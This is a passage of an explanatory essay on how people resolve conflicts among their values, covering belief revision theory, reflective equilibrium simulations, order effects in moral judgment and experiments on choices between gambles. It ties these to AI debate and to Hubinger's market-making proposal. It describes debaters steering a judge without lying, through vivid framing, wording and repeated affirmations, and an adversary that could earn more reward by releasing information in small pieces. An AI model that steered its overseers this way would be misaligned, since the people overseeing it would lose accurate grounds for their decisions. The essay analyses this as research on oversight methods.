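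If a judge is 95% sure of each of ten premises, and each could be wrong independently of the others, she should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If the ten together contradict a view of which she is 80% sure, she has to lower at least one of these two probabilities, because they cannot add up to more than 100%. But she may reasonably keep her view and conclude that one of the premises is wrong, even if she cannot say which. It is harder to attach percentages to values than to facts, but the same reasoning applies. A judge may fail to find the weak step in a long argument partly because the other side is skilled, and that failure doesn't oblige her to give up the commitment the argument targeted.

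### One proof and three repairs

The difficulty remains when the argument is short and the judge understands all of it. Suppose a health official has to choose between two programmes that cost the same, and she judges a debate about them. She has stated three commitments:

1. *Equal weight*: every death prevented counts the same, whatever the person's age.
2. *Young first*: one should save a 20-year-old before an 80-year-old.
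3. *Weight decides*: whom to save depends only on how much the deaths prevented count.

She can hold any two of these:

- With equal weight and young first, she thinks that the two deaths count the same but that something else favours the 20-year-old. For example, it may be fairer to help the person who has had less life so far.
- With equal weight and weight decides, she has no reason to prefer either person and might toss a coin.
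- With young first and weight decides, she thinks that preventing the younger person's death counts for more.

She cannot hold all three commitments, because if the two deaths count the same and nothing else matters, she has no reason to save the 20-year-old first.

Programme A would prevent 100 deaths among people aged about 80, who would each live another 8 years, for a total gain of 800 life-years. Programme B would prevent 60 deaths among people aged about 30, who would each live another 50 years, for a total gain of 3,000 life-years.

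| Commitment she drops | What she then compares | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| Young first | 100 deaths against 60 | A |
| Equal weight, so that she counts each death by the years left | 800 life-years against 3,000 | B |
| Weight decides | Deaths, which count equally, and something else she has yet to specify | Open |

Both debaters can begin with the same proof, and the judge can check every line of it. The debater for programme A then argues against the young-first commitment. It might say that her sympathy for the 20-year-old is a reflex, and ask whether she would tell an 80-year-old that his life counts for less. The debater for programme B argues against the equal-weight commitment, and might call it a slogan that nobody follows, since what a doctor gives a patient is always more time. Both debaters describe the conflict truthfully, but each recommends resolving it in the way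 that makes its own programme win.

The debater for programme B also has to argue for more than the table suggests. A judge who gives up equal weight can count a younger person's death for more by whatever amount she thinks right, and she doesn't have to count years. Programme B is better only if a death at 30 counts more than 100/60, or about 1.67, times as much as a death at 80. Counting by years left makes the ratio 50/8, or 6.25. If she thinks a death at 30 counts one and a half times as much, B's 60 deaths count as much as 90 of A's, and she should still choose A. A debater who moves straight from "these deaths don't count equally" to "so count the years" has persuaded her to count years without arguing for it.

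Neither debater has much reason to recommend dropping "weight decides", because doing so guarantees neither of them a win. Dropping it may still suit the judge best. She may feel both that nobody's death counts for less and that a young person has a special claim to be saved, and only "weight decides" forces her to choose between these. Without it, she would have to decide whether the claims of 60 younger people outweigh 40 additional deaths, and her three commitments don't settle this. A losing debater might suggest dropping it to keep a chance of winning, but she can't count on that.

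### What the logic of belief revision leaves open

Belief revision theory is the branch of logic that studies how to change a set of beliefs when at least one of them must be given up. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) introduces it with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black, so at least one of the statements must be given up. Gärdenfors writes that "logical considerations alone do not tell you which beliefs to give up".

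The standard theory comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, and logicians call it AGM after their initials. Its method is to look at the largest parts of the set that avoid the unwanted conclusion, in this case a contradiction. Logicians call these parts *remainders*. The official's commitments have three remainders:

- {equal weight, young first}
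- {equal weight, weight decides}
- {young first, weight decides}

A *selection function* picks one or more remainders as the most worth keeping, and she keeps only the commitments that appear in every remainder it picks. If it picks only the second pair, she drops young first and chooses programme A. If it picks both pairs that contain equal weight, she keeps equal weight and suspends judgment on the other two commitments. If it picks all three pairs, she keeps nothing, because no commitment is in every pair. The function can make seven different selections from the three remainders, and each leaves her with a different set of commitments.

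AGM restricts these choices through postulates, which are rules that any rational change of belief should obey. To see what they allow, suppose that the official starts with only equal weight and weight decides, which are consistent. A debater then describes the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old, and she accepts young first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists six basic postulates for such a revision:

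- *Closure*: her new beliefs include everything that follows from them.
- *Success*: they include the belief she has just accepted.
- *Inclusion*: they include nothing that doesn't follow from her old beliefs together with the new one.
- *Vacuity*: if the new belief conflicts with nothing, she simply adds it.
- *Consistency*: her new beliefs are consistent, provided that the one she accepted does not contradict itself.
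- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent statements have the same effect.

She can satisfy all six postulates by dropping either equal weight or weight decides. This is an instance of a general theorem that a method of revision obeys the six postulates exactly when some selection function produces it. Any selection function will do. Two further postulates require her to select according to a consistent ranking, but they don't specify the ranking. Gärdenfors thinks it would be a mistake to expect logic alone to determine the result. Lindström and Rabinowicz go further and allow several equally reasonable revisions instead of a single correct one.

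The success postulate does favour whichever commitment came last. In the example, that is "young first". If the official had started with "young first" and "weight decides", and a debater had then persuaded her to accept "equal weight", the same rule would have protected "equal weight". The rule makes sense for the black swan, where the new belief is an observation, but it makes little sense for values that the judge has held for years and a debater happens to mention in a certain order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the postulate is contestable even for factual beliefs. A debate format can avoid the problem by presenting all the conflicting commitments to the judge together and treating none of them as new.

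Under AGM, the change should also be as small as possible. Each of the official's three repairs gives up one commitment out of three, so this doesn't decide between them, but it does bear on how much of the chosen commitment she should keep. Someone who stops believing that all European swans are white can still believe that all of them are white except the one in the trap. Similarly, the official could give up equal weight and still hold that deaths count the same among people of the same age. If she counts by years left instead, she gives that up too, because a 30-year-old whose illness leaves him 10 years would count for a fifth as much as a healthy 30-year-old with 50. Her conflict was about age, so resolving it didn't require her to count sick people for less.

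### Measuring entrenchment before the debate

Gärdenfors chooses which belief to drop by *epistemic entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant a person is to give them up. When a person has to drop a belief, they drop the lowest-ranked one, or both if two tie for lowest. He and Makinson proved that a ranking that meets five conditions determines exactly what to give up, and conversely that such a ranking can be recovered from the choices of anyone who obeys all the postulates. One condition is that if one belief implies another, the implied belief ranks at least as high, because nobody can drop it and keep the first. None of the conditions determines whether "equal weight" ranks above "weight decides".

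Entrenchment originally concerned a belief's usefulness as well as people's reluctance to give it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more entrenched belief has more value for inquiry, so people should generally give up a single factual statement before a law of nature. Applying that advice to her values, the official would keep her two general principles, drop her verdict about the 20-year-old and choose programme A. But a verdict on a case can be a good reason to amend a principle, as when someone accepts lying to save a life and adds an exception to a rule against lying. A rule that always keeps the principle would decide the debate in favour of programme A before anyone had argued for it.

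Someone who runs debates could try to record the judge's ranking in advance. Following the theory, they could ask her which commitment she would give up if she could not keep both equal weight and young first, then ask the same about the other two pairs. Her answers would put the commitments in order without measuring how strongly she holds each one, and Gärdenfors does not assume that degrees of entrenchment can be measured. An auditor could then compare her ranking with the outcome. If young first was at the top and she abandoned it during the debate, the auditor could look for what changed her mind.

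These answers have several weaknesses as evidence of what the judge really values:

- They may go round in a circle. She might give up equal weight before young first, young first before weight decides, and weight decides before equal weight. No commitment is then the lowest.
- She may have no ranking. The conditions on entrenchment imply that for any two beliefs, one is at least as entrenched as the other, but a person may be as unable to rank two values as to rank a career in law and a career in music.
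- The questions are artificial. Any two of her commitments are consistent, so she has to imagine being unable to keep both without knowing why.
- The ranking belongs to the beliefs she had when she gave it. Gärdenfors defines entrenchment relative to a particular set of beliefs, and a debate is likely to add some.

The official's past conduct may be a better guide. The elenchus scholars Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith suggest that Socrates trusted his premises partly because they had survived repeated testing. Similarly, if the official has several times defended equal treatment of elderly patients even when she lost money or popularity by doing so, that is better evidence that this commitment is entrenched than her answer to a hypothetical question. Few judges will have such a record for every commitment a debater might challenge.

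### How a debater can change the ranking

A debater who knows the ranking can try to change it, sometimes by giving the judge useful information. The debater for programme A might point out that equal weight also supports her objection to neglecting disabled patients, so abandoning it would mean giving up more than she had realised. The debater for programme B might tell her something she did not know about the 80-year-olds, such as how many of their remaining 8 years they would spend in pain. Either point could give her good reason to rank her commitments differently.

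Other methods work without telling her anything new. A debater can describe the 20-year-old in detail, with a name and a family, and leave the 80-year-olds as a number. It can ask her early on to affirm equal weight, then ask again in slightly different words, so that when the conflict appears she would have to retract several statements to give up equal weight. It can also make one repair embarrassing, as it does with the question about telling an 80-year-old that his life counts for less. Callicles' account of Polus fits this case, because she may be more reluctant to reject a commitment aloud than to stop believing it.

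A debater can also choose the wording. "Nobody's death counts for less because they are old" and "nobody's death counts for more because they are young" make the same claim about the two patients, but the first sounds like a defence of the vulnerable and the second like indifference to a life cut short. Under the extensionality postulate, this difference should not matter, because only the content of a belief counts. Real judges may not obey that postulate, and an auditor can test this by giving some judges one wording and some the other before any argument begins. If judges give up equal weight more often under one wording, a debater could win cases by its choice of words, without giving judges a reason to prefer one repair to another.

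## Whether removing conflicts one by one leads to a single set of values

The health official chooses a different programme depending on which of her three commitments she gives up. This might not matter in the long run, because if she went on to remove every other conflict among her values, later corrections might undo a bad early choice, and she might arrive at the same values by any route. Irving and Askell's definition of alignment depends on something like this being true, because if different routes lead to different answers, an AI system has no single answer to act on.

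### From rules of logic to moral principles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman first proposed the procedure to explain how anyone can justify a rule of inference, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* In his version, a person adjusts rules and particular inferences to each other, instead of moral principles and cases. For example, a gambler may feel that a coin is due to land tails after five heads. If he also accepts that past tosses don't affect future ones, he has to give up that rule or his hunch, and on reflection he will probably give up the hunch.

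Rawls named the procedure and brought it into ethics. He replaced accepted inferences with *considered judgments*, which are moral views that a person forms when able to concentrate and that stay stable over time. They can concern single cases or be very general. Knight explains that a judgment is a view the person holds, while a principle is a proposed description of the person's outlook. On this account, the official's belief that every death counts the same is a judgment, even though it is general. A debater who tells her that all her views come down to saving as many life-years as possible is proposing a principle, which may describe her outlook badly.

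In 1979 Norman Daniels argued for including background theories as well. Philosophers call the result *wide* reflective equilibrium, and the version with only judgments and principles *narrow*. The official would have a reason to give up equal weight if she believed that death is bad because of the life it takes away, and a reason to keep it if she believed that a health service owes every citizen the same protection. A background theory can settle a conflict that her judgments and principles leave open, but only if she accepts the theory, and debaters can also argue about whether she should.

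### A computer model of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have mostly described reflective equilibrium through metaphors such as balance. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model exact enough to simulate. It has a fixed pool of sentences and a list of which sentences imply which others. At each stage the person has a set of commitments, which may conflict, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, measure how good the combination is:

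- *Fit* is highest when the principles imply all of the person's commitments and nothing else.
- *Systematicity* is highest when the theory has a single principle. It falls as the theory needs more principles to imply the same amount.
- *Faithfulness* is highest when the person still holds every commitment they started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use

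total = 0.35 × fit + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The person picks the theory that gives the highest total with their current commitments, then picks the commitments that give the highest total with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops.

The widower's views about his children fit the pattern of one of their examples, which uses seven sentences with no content. Suppose he has not yet stated a general principle and holds only the five judgments in the lower rows of this table.

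| View | At the start | If he ends with equal sums | If he ends with need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent should give each child the same amount | Not stated | Accepts | Rejects |
| Help should go to whoever needs it most | Not stated | Rejects | Accepts |
| Children with equal needs should get equal amounts | Accepts | Accepts | No view |
| He should divide his estate equally | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
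| He should not leave everything to his better-paid son | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| He was right to pay for his daughter's training and not his son's | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| A charity should help its poorest applicants first | Accepts | No view | Accepts |

His five judgments don't contradict one another, but neither principle is compatible with all of them. Dividing the estate equally goes against helping whoever needs it most, and paying for one child's training goes against giving each the same amount. In the simulation that Beisbart and colleagues describe, he would proceed as follows:

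1. He adopts the need principle. He also makes the judgment about equal needs a second principle, because the first doesn't imply it.
2. He changes his commitments to match, so he now thinks he should not divide the estate equally.
3. He drops the second principle, because one principle is simpler than two.
4. He drops the judgment about equal needs altogether, because his theory no longer implies it.

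Nothing changes after that. But the equal-sums end point has the same total, and the program picks between the two at random, so whether the son gets half the estate depends on chance. In a debate, it could depend on which debater was more skilful.

### The cost of simple principles

Step 4 is hard to defend because the need principle doesn't conflict with giving equal amounts to children with equal needs. The widower gives up that judgment only because his principle doesn't cover it.

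If he keeps the judgment as a second principle, fit is 1, and systematicity and faithfulness are each 1 − (1/7)² ≈ 0.980, for a total of 0.987. If he drops it, fit and systematicity are both 1, but faithfulness falls to 1 − (2/7)² ≈ 0.918 because he has abandoned or reversed two of his original views. The total is then 0.992, so he drops the judgment for a gain of only 0.005. If the weights on systematicity and faithfulness were swapped, keeping it would still score 0.987 but dropping it would score 0.955, so he would keep it.

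People hold many judgments that don't follow from a short list of principles. A procedure that rewards short lists will remove some of these judgments even when they don't conflict with anything else the person believes. A debater can apply the same pressure by asking the judge which principle supports a view and treating "I don't know" as a reason to abandon that view.

Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that real people are more committed to some views than to others, and say that the model could easily include this. They also note that if each person sets their own weights, the method gives little specific advice and may look arbitrary. But if the weights were fixed, the widower would have no say in how much to give up for a tidy theory, which is itself a question about his values. He makes no logical error if he prefers five untidy judgments to one neat principle.

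### How many end points the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points on the same seven sentences, and 95% of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible total. When they varied the weights instead, 88% did. Adjusting theory and commitments in turn is therefore a fairly reliable way to find a best state, but there may be more than one, as in the widower's case.

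Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to measure how often this happens. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each about seven sentences, and gave each set two random starting points. He counted only end points that had the highest possible total and a perfect fit between theory and commitments. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such end point, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to exactly one. In this model, a person's starting views therefore usually lead to a single end point, but people who start from different views usually reach different ones. Of the 2,444 pairs in which both starting points had a single end point, only 648 (27%) shared the same one.

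Two people who reach different end points are still compatible if they don't contradict each other, as when one has a view on a question and the other has none. By this looser standard, the process brought people together, and the share of compatible pairs rose from 7% to 31%. However, 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible.

Critics have also complained that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. The starting points for a set typically led to only 22 different end points, so most combinations of views do not survive the process. But in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in some end point and its negation in another, so with a suitable starting point, a person could finish on either side of any question. A single starting point allowed this in only 8 of 30,879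 cases.

The amount of agreement depended on the weights. When systematicity had a weight of 0.55, 34% of pairs shared an end point, and there were typically 16 end points. When its weight was 0.10 and faithfulness counted for more, 15% of pairs shared an end point, and there were typically 55. The pressure toward systematicity that produces agreement also made the widower drop a harmless judgment.

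These percentages come from random sentences, and real people in the same society presumably start out more alike. But Freivogel expects realistic cases to have more end points, because they involve far more than seven sentences and so produce more ties. He mentions that applying the method to a single principle about precaution involved over a hundred elements.

### Settling one conflict at a time

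At each step of this model, the person compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments, which nobody in a debate can do. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) instead models people who meet cases one at a time and settle each conflict as it comes up. In this second model, a case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a principle is a typical case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it.

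Suppose a woman thinks it is all right to break a promise when there is an emergency, the promise is minor and she gives warning, even if she does nothing to make up for it. She extends this to any case that differs in only one of these four features. She then comes across a case with no emergency, in which the person makes amends, and that seems all right too. It differs in two features, so her principle forbids it. She can bring it within the principle by changing one feature of her typical case, in either of two ways:

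- If she removes the emergency, her principle will also allow people to break serious promises with no emergency and no amends, as long as they give warning.
- If she adds the amends, her principle will forbid that.

She could also loosen the limit, put the case aside for later or decide to ignore her intuition. Baumgaertner and Lassiter treat all of these as correct uses of the method, but they can lead to different principles.

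Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who reflected separately. When the ten started with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even when they started with the same principle, they tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. They came close to agreement only when they also shared, among other things, the same habits for resolving conflicts, the same ranking of features and the same order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it implausible that real people would share so much.

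The model probably exaggerates how much early choices matter, because people in it never reopen a case they have settled. Baumgaertner and Lassiter assumed this to guarantee that everyone would reach an equilibrium. A judge who can go back to earlier answers has a better chance of correcting them, but she may never reach an equilibrium.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Experiments with professional philosophers suggest that the order of cases matters outside simulations too. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and other people versions of the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the boxcar. People who read Push first were more likely to judge the two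 cases alike, and the effect was about as large for philosophers as for the others.

The order also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed the *doctrine of double effect*, a general principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect of achieving it. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The experiment also included a pair of cases about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver is more to blame if he happens to kill someone. When the order of both pairs favoured treating the cases differently, 70% endorsed double effect, compared with 28% when both orders favoured treating them alike. Among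 philosophers with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) tested whether reflection would help. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the rest.

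The delay did not detectably reduce the order effect. Overall, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. In a variant called Drop, where the man falls through a trapdoor instead of being pushed, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers were as susceptible as everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the pair alike when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

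Most of the change was in the ratings of Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), its average was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. People who had just condemned pushing the man apparently judged the switch more harshly too. Schwitzgebel suspects this is partly because they wanted to be consistent. If so, trying to be consistent made their second verdict depend on which case happened to come first, rather than correcting for the order.

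The evidence about principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, the order of cases affected philosophers' endorsement of double effect and of a principle about moral luck, but not of a principle about harmful acts and omissions. Among people outside philosophy, order affected only the last of these three. In the 2015 study, order no longer affected philosophers' endorsement of double effect, with 59% endorsing it when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The choice of cases still had some influence. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

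A minute or two of thought is far less than the unlimited time in Irving and Askell's definition, and longer reflection might remove the order effect. Judges' views about their own families may also be more stable than their views about hypothetical boxcars. But 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and double effect before the experiment, and the order effect was no smaller for them.

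### Whether the end point is what the person really wants

If reflection can end in several places, it is unclear why any one of them should count as what the person really wants. Even a single end point might not count. Someone with cruel but perfectly consistent values has no conflict to remove, so the procedure would leave the cruelty in place. Freivogel traces the objection that people's starting values survive reflection back to Peter Singer in 1974.

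Defenders reply that wide equilibrium exposes people to facts and theories that may conflict with their values. T. M. Scanlon and Folke Tersman add that learning of other people's disagreement can be a reason to revise. Such exposure and disagreement make a bad starting point less likely to survive, but they don't rule it out. Freivogel's answer is pluralism, the view that several end points can each be justified for people in different situations. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way of justifying beliefs, but it is less helpful to someone who has to act. Even if both of the widower's end points are justified, he still has to choose one way to divide his estate.

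The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the underlying idea in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). On this view, what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Carlsmith had found it attractive, but came to doubt that it can provide an authoritative standard, because someone has to decide what counts as idealising. He considers three ways to do so:

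- *Choose a procedure without consulting the person*, such as giving them all the relevant information. A being that knew everything might be so alien that its preferences would carry no authority for the person. Facts alone also don't determine how to weigh two conflicting values.
- *Use the procedure the person favours now.* People can be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value, and they can be wrong about it.
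- *Use the procedure the idealised person would favour.* This is circular. It also excludes very little, since someone who has been through brainwashing may sincerely approve of it.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn him into one too. After reading it, he would think he had seen something true, but he now regards it as brainwashing. Carlsmith asks whether the altruist's idealised self should have read the novel, and doubts that anything independent of the altruist's own choice settles the question.

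He concludes that people should treat their possible idealised selves as advisers. They have to decide for themselves which to listen to, and in doing so they partly create their values. On this view, the widower may have no hidden preference between equal sums and need that a debater could uncover. He has to decide what kind of father to be, and a debater who tells him what he "really" wants is making that decision for him.

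Carlsmith also allows that the advisers may agree on a good deal, and that this would be a reason to listen to them. At both of the widower's end points, he should not leave everything to his son. A debate could establish that much without showing how he should divide the estate.

### Arguing until nothing changes the judge's mind

A proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger aims directly at the end point. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary:

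1. The predictor estimates what the judge will think when the process is over.
2. The adversary produces an argument intended to move the judge as far as possible from that estimate.
3. The predictor makes a new estimate that takes the argument into account.
4. The two systems repeat this until the estimate stops moving. Users then discard the adversary and put their questions to the predictor.

The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose the predictor gives a 70% chance that the official will choose programme A, and the adversary has an argument that would lower it to 40%. The adversary is like a trader who can bet against A at the old price and then publish the argument. Once no trader can profit in this way, the price reflects every argument that could move it. Hubinger therefore describes the result as an estimate of "a sort of reflective equilibrium". He thinks it should come closer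 to a real one than ordinary debate does, because it considers every potentially convincing argument, not only those for the two most convincing positions.

The adversary must care only about its next move. Otherwise it could collect more reward by releasing information in small pieces.

A stable point may not exist. Commenters on the proposal pointed out that, whatever answer the judge might give, the adversary may be able to say something that changes it. For example, if the academic with circular preferences is predicted to choose contract A, the adversary can remind her that C pays $1,000 more. If the predicted choice is C, it can point out that B is more prestigious, and if the predicted choice is B, that A is more prestigious still. She settles on a contract only if seeing all these arguments together changes how she responds to them. Hubinger replies to a similar objection that an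 adversary has no lasting reason to use a bad argument if a later argument would undo its effect. This reply works when the judge can recognise the later argument as the better one, but none of the academic's three comparisons is a mistake that the others correct.

Even when a stable point exists, it may be the wrong answer. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones, and hopes that cross-examination would expose the lies. Cross-examination helps less with values, because a debater can steer the judge without lying. Another commenter asked what would happen if someone asked an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about that for centuries since. A predictor trained on questions that judges can settle quickly would have little basis for estimating where such a long argument ends.

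The judge's predicted view is stable when the adversary has no argument left that would change it. This may be because the judge has finished reflecting, but it can also happen for other reasons. Suppose the adversary persuades the widower early on to adopt the need principle. Its later arguments for treating his children equally may fail because he has already given up the judgments they rely on. Had he heard those arguments first, he might have settled just as firmly on equal sums. In that case, his view is stable because of which arguments he happened to hear first.

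Someone could check for this by repeating the process with the arguments in different orders. If the widower's predicted final view varied between runs, no single run would have found the answer he gives on reflection. If it was always the same, that would be better evidence that the process had found his answer, though not proof. Carlsmith says an idea could be so gripping that it takes over every version of a person, whatever route they take and however hard they try to avoid it. Every run would then produce the same view, even if the person came to accept the idea for reasons they would have rejected before hearing it.

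## What people change when their choices about risk are shown to conflict

In a simulation of reflective equilibrium, the program determines which commitment a person gives up. Economists have also observed real people making this decision, mostly with choices between gambles. Gambles work well because an axiom can state exactly which choices conflict, and researchers can pay people according to what they choose. The best-known person to revise his choices was a founder of the theory that the axioms belong to.

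### Savage and the Allais problem

In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage was at a conference in Paris to present a theory of rational choice. Under this theory, a person should value a gamble by its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais gave him two hypothetical problems. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe them using the amounts of money in Savage's later account. The first is a choice between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is a choice between Gambles 3 and 4.

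| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as he expected many of his readers would. In the first problem, a chance at a bigger fortune does not seem worth even a small risk of losing a guaranteed one. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly the same, so the bigger prize seems better.

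These choices contradict his theory. Let *a* be the value he puts on $500,000 and *b* the value he puts on $2,500,000, with a value of zero for winning nothing. If he prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then *a* > 0.10*b* + 0.89*a*, which simplifies to 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*. If he prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then 0.10*b* > 0.11*a*, so no values of *a* and *b* fit both preferences.

Savage could have decided that his theory was wrong. Instead he rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

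| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so he reasoned from what he called the *sure-thing principle* that he could ignore them. His example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would. The businessman should therefore buy it even without knowing who will win.

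Once Savage ignored the last 89 tickets, both problems became the same choice between $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he would rather have the $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original choices.

The sure-thing principle didn't require this particular change. Someone who would take the ten chances in eleven should keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Someone who thinks certainty is valuable in itself could keep both original choices and reject the principle, as Allais did. Savage's table makes rejecting the principle less tempting because, as Dietrich and colleagues point out, his new description of the two problems hides the difference between them. Gamble 1 is the only one without risk, which is obvious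 in the first table but easy to miss in Savage's.

### Letting people choose what to change

Savage had a theory to defend, so his change of mind is weak evidence of what other people would do. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They used *neutral confrontation*, which means showing people their inconsistency without arguing for any repair, and letting them leave it as it is. The experiment had three stages:

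1. Participants saw a series of rules for choosing between lotteries. For each one, they decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves.
2. They chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the rules on them.
3. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had selected, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

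One randomly selected decision determined each person's pay, so anyone who selected a rule risked having it pick a lottery they didn't want. Six of the rules were axioms of decision theory:

- *Transitivity*: the rule against circular preferences, such as the academic's.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: someone who chooses A from A, B and C also chooses A when only A and B are available.
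- *Independence*: someone who chooses A over B also chooses a given chance of A over the same chance of B, provided the rest of the lottery is the same. Savage's first answers to Allais broke this axiom.
- *Branch independence*: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with something else in both doesn't change the choice.
- *Stochastic dominance*: if one lottery gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount, the person chooses it.
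- *Consistency*: someone who chooses A over B does so every time.

Nielsen and Rehbeck added six *control axioms*, each the reverse of a real one, to check whether people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A. Participants selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10%.

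People who had selected an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it on 30% of the relevant questions, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance. There were 468 conflicts between choices and real axioms, and 124 between choices and control axioms.

| What participants did | Conflicts with a real axiom | Conflicts with a control axiom |
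|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made changes that left a conflict | 3% | 11% |

When participants resolved a conflict between their choices and a real axiom, they usually changed their choices to follow the axiom. They usually kept their choices when the conflict was with a control axiom, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to be unappealing, so they were not simply following whatever rule appeared on the screen. But in a fifth of the control conflicts, people changed their choices to follow the control axiom, in some cases apparently just because they had earlier said yes to it.

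More than a third of the conflicts with real axioms remained. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that tiredness was partly responsible. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity with a given axiom and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where refusing a rule cost $1 and people therefore had more conflicts to review, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Other participants may have understood the conflict but disliked every way of removing it, like the student Lichtenstein interviewed. The data can't be used to distinguish these participants from the tired ones, because both left their choices unchanged.

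### Which axioms people correct their choices to fit

The 47% average combines very different rates. Participants changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives and 66% of conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence and 29% of conflicts with stochastic dominance.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They objected that the original analysis treated several answers from the same person as if they came from different people, and gave more weight to axioms with more questions. In their analysis, people changed their choices to fit an axiom significantly more often than to fit its reverse for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

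They then tested the second of these online with 451 people in the United States. Participants corrected on average 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its reverse. This supports the original finding, but people made far fewer corrections than in the laboratory. They were also less discriminating about rules. The axiom was selected by 78% and its reverse by 51%, so at least 29% must have selected both, although the two rules give opposite instructions.

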